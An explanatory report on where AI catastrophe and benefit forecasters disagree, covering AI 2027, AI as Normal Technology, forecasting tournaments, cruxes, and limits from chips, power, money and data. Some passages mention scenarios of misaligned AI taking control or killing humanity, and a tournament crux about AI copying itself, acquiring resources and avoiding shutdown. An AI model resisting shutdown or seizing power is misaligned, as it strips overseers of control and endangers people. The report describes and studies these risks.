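# Where forecasters of AI catastrophe and forecasters of AI benefit disagree about obstacles to AI progress

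## Who disagrees, and what counts as an obstacle to AI progress?

Forecasters disagree about how long the rapid AI progress of the 2020s can last and how it will affect humanity. Catastrophe forecasters give a substantial probability to AI causing a catastrophe for humanity this century. Benefit forecasters expect AI to do mostly good and give catastrophe a low probability. Much of their disagreement concerns obstacles, meaning anything that would slow the growth of AI capabilities or of their use ("bottleneck" means the same). Anyone who expects superhuman AI within a year or two must believe that limits on chips, electricity and data, and the difficulty of research, will not delay it beyond then. People who expect decades of gradual change usually believe that at least one of these will slow progress, or that offices, hospitals and courts will adopt AI slowly, however capable it is.

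### The catastrophe forecasters

The best-known forecast on this side comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes Eli Lifland and is directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had, and described in detail how that might happen. Their scenario depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI systems improve AI systems, a process also called recursive self-improvement (RSI). In one of the two endings, AI agents kill all humans by mid-2030, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

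The title misled many readers about the forecast. The team thought 2027 was the most likely year, or close to it, but their medians, the dates by which each of them gave even odds, were somewhat later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published. In November 2026 the group's forecasts moved earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The magazine Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo's own comment, "I am scared, sad, and angry."

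Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, expects that if AI goes through the feedback loop of self-improvement, the resulting systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano wants developers to pause until security and alignment (training AI to act in line with human values) are in much better shape.

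Six months is an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover; Mother Jones puts their consensus at a few years. The magazine also describes them as a small world. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project changed their forecast dates after reading a METR estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, so the alarm at the two organizations is not independent evidence.

### The benefit forecasters

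Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote "AI as Normal Technology", the essay that most people contrast with *AI 2027*. In their newsletter of the same name, they compare AI to electricity and object to the label "AI skeptics". They write that AI's effects on society will be "slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", because many of the limits lie outside the AI system. They also argue that people can keep control of AI without first solving alignment, and that keeping control does not seem particularly hard.

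That makes them benefit forecasters, though with reservations. They expect social effects that nobody can predict, including harmful ones. They decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios are meaningful only to people who already share the other side's assumptions. They also call their view as much a prescription as a prediction.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) calls the wider group's view "responsible AI scepticism". Dan Williams, who says he sympathises with it, applies the term to people who accept that capabilities are growing fast and don't claim that deep learning is about to stop working, but who doubt that AI will soon automate most AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world shortly after arriving. He includes Narayanan, the psychologist Steven Pinker and, through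 a linked interview, Ege Erdil, lead author of a model that combines AI forecasting with the economics of automation. The technology writer Ramez Naam also criticises the intelligence-explosion forecast. Erdil and Naam are in this camp because of their views on speed, which leave open what they think about harm.

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on questions that resolve within a few years. That record does not guarantee accuracy on an event without precedent. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave lower odds of an AI catastrophe than specialists did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recounts that the two groups still disagreed substantially after months of structured discussion.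 The label "benefit forecaster" fits superforecasters only loosely, because giving low odds of catastrophe is a weaker claim than expecting great benefit.

### Speed and harm are separate questions

How fast AI will advance and whether the result will be good are separate questions, though debates tend to conflate them. After finishing the first ending of its scenario, the AI Futures Project wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises, so a single view of the early years can lead to either outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that their essay's economic argument (adoption will be slow) and safety argument (control is feasible) overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other.

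In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined where arguments about AI risk diverge. They used several language models to break guests' statements on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, then sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and values. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Speakers on opposite sides rarely disagreed about current facts.

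One of the pairs they compared is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks gradual development and countermeasures will keep the danger manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. A chip shortage affects how fast capabilities arrive but has little to do with whether a failure is recoverable. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, and the method captures the reasons people give in public, which may not be their actual reasons.

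Crossing speed with harm gives four positions.

| | Serious risk of catastrophe | Mostly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra, Christiano | Sam Altman |
| **Slow** | No clear holder; Yampolskiy's argument would fit, his dates would not | Narayanan and Kapoor; LeCun |

Kokotajlo and colleagues quote Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the company is aiming at superintelligence and a "glorious future", which places him among those who expect fast progress and are hopeful about it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would fit less well in that group. Sarma and colleagues use him as their example of someone who expects powerful AI very soon, but he has written long essays about both the benefits (*Machines of Loving Grace*) and confronting the risks (*The Adolescence of Technology*).

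Almost no forecasters expect both slow progress and catastrophe. Yampolskiy's reasoning is compatible with slow progress, since a system that nobody can control permanently is dangerous whenever it arrives, but he disagrees with LeCun partly because he expects it sooner. Critics who think job losses and misinformation deserve attention ahead of extinction would fill this group if it included harms short of catastrophe.

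"Slow" also covers two different beliefs. LeCun thinks the technology itself will take longer, because language models lack a working model of the world and researchers will need another design. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on society to be slow, but they don't predict slow progress in the laboratory. The word is also relative. In a 2018 essay that Sarma and colleagues cite, Christiano defined a *slow* takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, which is extremely fast by any historical standard.

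### The obstacles in dispute

Obstacles to AI progress can be sorted by the stage they affect. Narayanan's slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology* separate invention (a new method, such as the large language model) from innovation (a product that uses it, such as an AI code editor) and from diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. Diffusion is the economists' term for adoption, here the spread of AI through firms and institutions. An obstacle to invention limits what AI can do, while an obstacle to innovation or diffusion limits its use.

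In the table, "compute" means the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them, or conduct research experiments. A "benchmark" is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems.

| Obstacle | What it means | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factories can make only so many of the processors that supply compute. | Capability and use |
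| Power | Data centres may want more electricity than suppliers can deliver in time. | Capability and use |
| Money | Investors may stop paying for ever larger systems. | Capability and use |
| Data | Developers may run out of good human-written text for training. | Capability |
| Slow or costly experiments | Researchers must wait for test runs and pay for them, however quickly AI writes the code. | Capability |
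| Ideas that get harder to find | Each further advance may take more research effort than the last. | Capability |
| Weak transfer from tests to real tasks | A system may do well on a benchmark and badly at the job the benchmark imitates. | Mainly use |
| Learning that needs real-world use | AI may acquire some skills only through practice in real settings, at the pace those settings allow. | Capability, by way of use |
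| Slow adoption | People, firms and regulators take time to change how they work. | Use |

Chips, power and money appear under both headings because the same hardware trains new systems and runs existing ones for customers. Money also connects obstacles that look unrelated. If firms adopt AI slowly, developers earn less and have less to spend on the next generation of chips, unless investors cover the difference.

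The need to learn from real-world use is the hardest obstacle to classify, and the two camps' best-known members disagree about it directly. Their 2025 joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans can do. Narayanan and Kapoor believe nobody will build such a system in a laboratory, because building it will take a feedback loop with the real world. If they are right, slow adoption holds back capability as well as use. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, which can happen inside a company before most of the economy has changed.

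Weak transfer limits the use of AI, since a firm cannot hand over work that a system does unreliably. It also casts doubt on the measurements everyone uses to judge capability. Both camps accept in the Asterisk statement that there is a gap between benchmark scores and real usefulness, but they disagree about how large it is.

Arguments over these obstacles often use two measurements. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A research speed-up, sometimes called uplift, is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it.

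### RAND's three cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast on a larger question. Sarma and colleagues divide the disagreement about AI timelines into three cruxes.

The *capability* crux is whether developers can reach AGI by giving present designs more compute and data or need fundamentally new approaches. It covers the data obstacle and, in part, weak transfer. Sarma and colleagues would look for the answer in training runs costing $10 billion or more, and in whether the resulting systems can handle tasks unlike those they were trained on.

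The *diffusion* crux is how quickly AGI-level systems, once they exist, would transform the economy and society. The obstacles here include slow adoption, regulation, liability and the need for robots and factories. The RAND team thinks evidence may not settle this crux gradually, because quick sign-ups and a lack of economic effects are both compatible with either view.

The *takeoff* crux is how quickly capabilities would keep improving after AI reaches human level on key cognitive tasks. The most relevant obstacles are expensive experiments and ideas that get harder to find. Besides the rapid and gradual positions, Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" position, in which superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research. The share of AI research done by AI systems would be the most direct evidence, though AI companies hold most of that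 data internally.

The scheme separates the speed of AI progress from the speed of economic change, which people often confuse, because capabilities could advance quickly inside laboratories while the economy barely changed. The scheme covers only timing and has no crux about whether the outcome will be good. The report also calls for some care because of how it was written. RAND states that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting while human researchers directed, checked and revised it, and that the team had to correct invented citations and overconfident claims in the drafts. The report is useful for organising other people's arguments but adds no new evidence.

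The disputants also disagree about which questions are cruxes. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, treats recursive self-improvement as central to his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. They reply in *AI as Normal Technology* that it is not a crux for them, because an AI system cannot remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

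## Where do the two camps' forecasts part?

For most of the period since 2022, the two camps made similar forecasts for the next few years but very different ones for the rest of the century. They disagreed about what would happen once AI could do most human cognitive work. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates so much earlier that the camps no longer agreed about the near term either.

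### Eight weeks of structured argument

The fullest comparison of the camps comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments but disagreed about extinction. To find out why, the institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement.

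The researchers recruited 11 people who were "concerned" about AI and 11 who were "sceptical". Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by members of the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so neither group's median is an estimate of what experts or forecasters in general believe. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

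The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running would not count, even if those people had little or no say.

| Question | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
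|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (forecast at the start) | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same question (forecast at the end) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| At least one of several severe outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

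Neither group changed its forecasts much over eight weeks of argument, and some of the change was due to outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because AI risk had begun getting attention from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two groups were not talking past each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys.

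### Agreement about capability, disagreement about power

The third row of the table is surprising because both groups were close to 90% confident that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the sceptics were marginally more confident. But someone who expected the milestone in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2090 could both have answered 90%, so we can infer little from this agreement about how much the groups thought obstacles would slow AI before 2100.

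Some sceptics also qualified their answer, arguing that a "long tail" of tasks would still need humans even if AI could do most cognitive work, and that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe damage.

The groups were 405 years apart on when AI would replace humans as the main force in the world. To qualify, AI would have to dominate humans at least as thoroughly as humans dominated other species in 2023. The concerned participants expected this within about 22 years. Taken together, the sceptics' medians imply a period of several centuries in which machines outperform people at almost all paid intellectual work but people still run the world.

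Answers to this question depend on more than how fast people expect AI to progress. Someone who expected humanity to willingly hand its decisions to well-behaved AI could give an early date without expecting a disaster, and Rosenberg and colleagues note that not every participant would have seen the change as bad. Many participants in both groups also stressed that they had little confidence in such distant forecasts.

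### Measuring what would change a forecaster's mind

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, mostly questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift their forecasts for 2100. The researchers ranked the candidates by two measures.

The *value of information* (VOI) of a question is how much learning its answer would change one person's belief, in expectation. "In expectation" means averaged over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the size of the effects with two hypothetical forecasters:

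| | Forecast of catastrophe now | Chance that the crux happens | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The weighted average of the concerned forecaster's two possible later forecasts equals her present one: (0.2 × 6.2) + (0.8 × 29.7) = 25. This is true of any consistent forecaster, because someone who expected the answer to lower her forecast on average should have lowered it already. A question is more informative when the two later forecasts are further apart.

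The researchers compare each question with an oracle who reveals whether AI causes a catastrophe. At least half the participants in each group had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle. The two hypothetical forecasters illustrate this, and the figures fit a calculation based on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. By that calculation, the crux would remove about 5% of the concerned forecaster's uncertainty and about 9% of the sceptic's, while the oracle would remove all of it.

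The *value of discrimination* (VOD) of a question is the expected change in the difference between two people's beliefs if they learn the answer. The researchers applied it to pairs of one concerned participant and one sceptic. They call a question a convergent crux if the answer would bring a pair closer together on average, and a divergent crux if it would push them further apart. A question can have a high VOI for both people and no VOD, since both may change their minds a great deal without getting any closer on average.

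One of the best convergent cruxes, labeled "ARC Evals" after METR's former name, is whether METR or a similar group will find before 2030 that an AI system can copy itself autonomously, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair on this measure, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.48, a reduction of about 1.2 points, or 5.35%. The starting gap is larger than the difference between the two groups' medians because it belongs to one particular pair. Since 21.48 is an average over both answers, the actual answer could change that pair's gap by considerably more or less.

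Either answer to this crux would give one side a reason to reconsider. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive but said they would respond to a real demonstration of dangerous abilities. The concerned participants would worry less if years of further progress produced no such demonstration.

A 5% reduction is small for one of the best questions that 22 people could find in eight weeks. Rosenberg and colleagues knew of no earlier project that had applied such measures to AI forecasting questions, so it is hard to say how small. Better questions may exist, and they invited readers to suggest some.

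### Why economic effects and capability gains were weak cruxes

Arguments about obstacles usually depend on how fast AI's abilities are growing and how AI is affecting the economy. In the study, near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be strong cruxes. A participant could learn that AI had hit or overcome an obstacle by 2030 without changing their forecast of catastrophe very much.

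The questions that mattered most to the concerned participants tended to involve alignment and alignment research, while those that mattered most to the sceptics tended to involve the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Evidence that settled one group's main uncertainty would therefore often leave the other group unmoved. One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could reflect deference to friends and colleagues, but the researchers think it more likely that participants would see such a change among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence.

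Rosenberg and colleagues identify four long-term expectations that drove the gap in risk forecasts:

- how long AI will take to far exceed humans in all relevant domains
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

Only the first item is about speed, and it concerns a much higher level of ability than the 95% milestone on which the groups agreed. Evidence about chips or research costs is directly relevant to it. That evidence is also indirectly relevant to the last item, because slower progress gives society more time to respond, but it has little to do with the other two.

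The sceptics based their expectations on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group based theirs on the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

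The groups' forecasts were closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These harms included extinction caused by AI, misaligned AI halving the human population, and AI reducing average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median forecasts were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned participants placed most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium. Timing therefore seems to explain much of the original gap, but because the researchers changed both the period and the list of harms, we can't tell how much of the convergence comes from timing alone.

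The sceptics did not regard their numbers as reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, since both were far too high.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), but the data are still from 2023. The participants were judging which developments *would* change their minds, and people can be wrong about that.

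### The near-term agreement of 2025

In July 2025, two years after the study, a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, had a similar result. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini tried to find questions about the next few years on which the two camps held strong and opposing views. They were surprised to find none.

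Carlini then drafted the joint essay that appeared in Asterisk in November 2025, and the authors of both works revised it until it represented their views. They agreed on the following forecasts:

- AI would probably not reach strong AGI before 2029.
- The world of early 2029 would look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs.
- AI would not be able to discover new science independently by then.
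- AI would eventually matter at least as much as the internet.
- By 2027 or 2028, AI might match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still fail at a simple errand such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

The last two statements are weaker than they look, because the authors said only that the first was possible and that the second would not surprise them much. People with very different expectations could agree to both. The forecasts about early 2029 commit the authors to more, though the *AI 2027* authors accepted the one about strong AGI "only barely".

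Both groups also thought AI would behave like a normal technology until it reached strong AGI. Before then, whenever AI automated one part of the research process, another part would become the bottleneck, so research would speed up only moderately. Industries would hand over tasks gradually, as they came to trust AI and built the systems to use it. *AI 2027* added in a footnote that AI might begin to depart from this pattern somewhat before the first strong AGI.

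In return, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful if developers built and deployed strong AGI within ten years. The two camps therefore disagreed largely about when strong AGI would arrive. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no median, but they did not expect strong AGI any time soon, and they expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

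The two sides also disagreed about how long AI would go on making errors that no competent person would make. The *AI 2027* team thought developers would plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer. Reliability matters to the argument over obstacles because a hospital or a court cannot easily use a system that is excellent on average but occasionally makes disastrous errors.

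In Asterisk, both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor thought other safeguards could help manage the effects of AI even without alignment. *AI 2027* agreed for weaker systems but expected those safeguards to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman. Their disagreement about safety therefore depends heavily on how capable AI becomes, and so on whether the obstacles to AI progress hold.

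### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project first moved its forecast dates later, then moved them earlier during 2026. Its members have used several milestones, so the rows in this table are not all directly comparable. An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* meets a similar test for all of AI research, which makes it the harder milestone.

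| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031, Larsen 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians: Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035, Larsen 2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the team's forecasters: likely in 2027 |

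The April figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reported that Lifland's forecast had moved by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described their dates as only slightly earlier than before. Less than three months later, after METR's estimate for Anthropic, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher jumped from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

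In the November update, Lifland and colleagues put the probability that *top-expert-dominating AI* would arrive before 2028 at 35–65%. They define this as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and it could automate all white-collar work. This is the closest of their current milestones to the strong AGI described in the Asterisk essay. A year earlier, none of the three authors had a median before 2030. One of the essay's firmest points of agreement was that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and anyone near the top of the new range can no longer believe that.

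The team's dates assume that no slowdown will happen, although the team wants one. If governments or companies adopted a slowdown and 2027 passed without the predicted events, that would not show whether the forecast was right.

Lifland and colleagues reached their dates by several routes:

- A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, gives July or September 2027.
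- Projecting Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027.
- Projecting what staff say about how much AI speeds up their own work gives mid-2028, although such reports may be too optimistic.
- The team's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match their reading of METR's estimate, and a later date when the runs must also match a slower pace in May 2026.

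The rough agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them depend on information from one company. The full model also failed a recent test, since even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had given a less than 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the team now infers for November 2026. The team's preliminary analysis of what went wrong reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because of the urgency and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

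Not all other forecasters followed them. Mowshowitz, who also worries about catastrophe, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought some people were overreacting, and also that many of them were reacting late to evidence that had been available for months.

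Ramez Naam rejected the forecasts more thoroughly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026. He argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than the influential charts imply, and that the gap was widening. Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree about what AI can do now, which is a new kind of disagreement. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests on opposite sides rarely disputed current facts.

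### Kokotajlo and Erdil compared

Later that month Kokotajlo spoke with Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the interviewer Patel (2026) said they disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He put Erdil's estimate at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%.

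Erdil was talking about a *software-only singularity*, in which the supply of compute stays fixed, as does, roughly, the supply of data that AI did not generate. Better AI systems use those same resources more efficiently to improve AI further, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it dies out. As a rough illustration, he imagined ten years of progress in six months. He gave this a 10–20% chance "over the next three years", which runs to late 2029. The 20% in Patel's summary is the top of Erdil's range, with a deadline almost a year earlier than his. The figure of over 50% for Kokotajlo also came from Erdil.

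Kokotajlo answered that AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. Progress would then more likely than not accelerate a great deal, and weaknesses of present systems, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something, would disappear fairly quickly. If full automation in 2027 and the acceleration after it each had a 60% chance, the chance of both would be 36%. So to put the overall chance before 2029 above 50%, Kokotajlo has to think that full automation is fairly likely in 2028 if it doesn't happen in 2027, and be fairly confident about the acceleration that follows.

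According to Patel, the two agreed that this was not a huge difference in probability. Their dates look much further apart, with Erdil's median for full automation at 2040 and Kokotajlo expecting superintelligence in 2027. Both comparisons are fair, but the medians make the practical disagreement look bigger than it is. A median of 2040 still allows a sizeable chance of an explosion within three years, and a government deciding whether to prepare would care more about that chance than the median.

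Erdil's position has changed considerably. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 episode of the same podcast, he and Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. They were still optimistic about AI's effects, expecting the economy eventually to double every year or two. Erdil still doubts the software feedback loop, but he now considers its probability too high to ignore.

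Whether Erdil and Kokotajlo have converged depends on how the gap is measured. In a conversation published by the research group Epoch AI, Erdil recalled a November 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra. Kokotajlo expected the shortest wait, Cotra's was about three times as long, and Erdil's was about three times as long as Cotra's, or roughly nine times Kokotajlo's. In November 2026, Erdil's median was about 13 years away and Kokotajlo's was about one. Their milestones are not identical, so the ratio is only approximate, but it has not obviously fallen. These figures suggest that both men have shortened their forecasts without coming closer in proportion.

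They also differed about harm. Kokotajlo said that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control and misaligned AI will be in charge within a couple of years. He was correcting Patel, who had introduced him as believing that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. They also discussed how AI that far outnumbers and outthinks humanity would treat people, and whether it means much that current systems mostly seem nice. Forecasting chip supplies or research speed would not resolve either question. They did agree that the world needs a realistic plan in either case, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a global treaty.

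Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

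## Will chips, power, money or data run short?

AI developers need chips, electricity to run them, money to pay for both, and data to train on. Progress was rapid in 2026 even though some of these were already scarce, and most warnings of a serious slowdown are about 2027 to 2030. Money is the hardest of the four to keep increasing at the recent rate, because spending has to grow far faster than the economy.

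### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and *AI scaling*. "Hyperscalers" are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used in the largest training runs, since 2020 | about 5x |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023–2025 | about 4x |
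| Compute in the world's largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | about 3.3x (doubling every seven months) |
| The world's total stock of AI compute, 2025 | about 3x |
| Compute of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | about 2.5x |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | about 1.7x |
| Compute that a dollar buys | about 1.3x |

The first row is the least certain for recent years because companies have published little about their training runs since early 2025. Epoch AI gives a range of 4x to 6x. The largest run it knows of is still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic).

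Growth at the top of the table is hard to sustain. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it is 125 times as large after three years. A dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, or about 2.2 times as much after three years. Spending therefore has to rise about 57-fold (125 ÷ 2.2), almost quadrupling every year. Capital spending that grows 70% a year rises only about fivefold in three years.

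The answer depends on how quickly chips get cheaper. In 2025 companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute as in 2024, while hyperscalers' capital spending rose by about 70%, so compute per dollar may have improved by about 60%. Even after three years of improvement at that rate, companies would still need to spend 31 times as much.

AI developers can increase their computing power faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates, more tentatively than in its usual data work, that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest serves other purposes, such as choosing what appears in an Instagram feed. In one illustration, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute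 each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does. To keep up fourfold growth, the whole industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. A trillion dollars is almost 1% of world output, so a 57-fold increase would take about half of world output.

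Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) was more optimistic, but it looked only as far as 2030. It examined power, chips, data and the unavoidable delays inside a training run, and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the size of Grok 4's run, and developers would reach it in late 2029 if training runs grew fourfold each year. The two conclusions are compatible, because the trend may well last until about 2029 and then become very hard to continue.

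### Chips

A leading AI chip has a logic die, which does the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, joined by advanced packaging. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of that packaging and memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. Chip designers can therefore get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but they can get much more memory or packaging only if manufacturers expand production.

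Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* recounts that packaging ran short first, in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A memory shortage would raise that share, but so would the larger amount of memory in newer chips.

Chip manufacturers are expanding. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion on new capacity that year. Customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Growth in the compute sold each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold now. Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant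 and could be a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

The nearest shortage affects the use of AI more than its training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the newest Nvidia chips could generate if they all ran one large open model. At the end of 2025, this capacity was between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text the model had to read for each request. Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, but it was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing about 3.4-fold.

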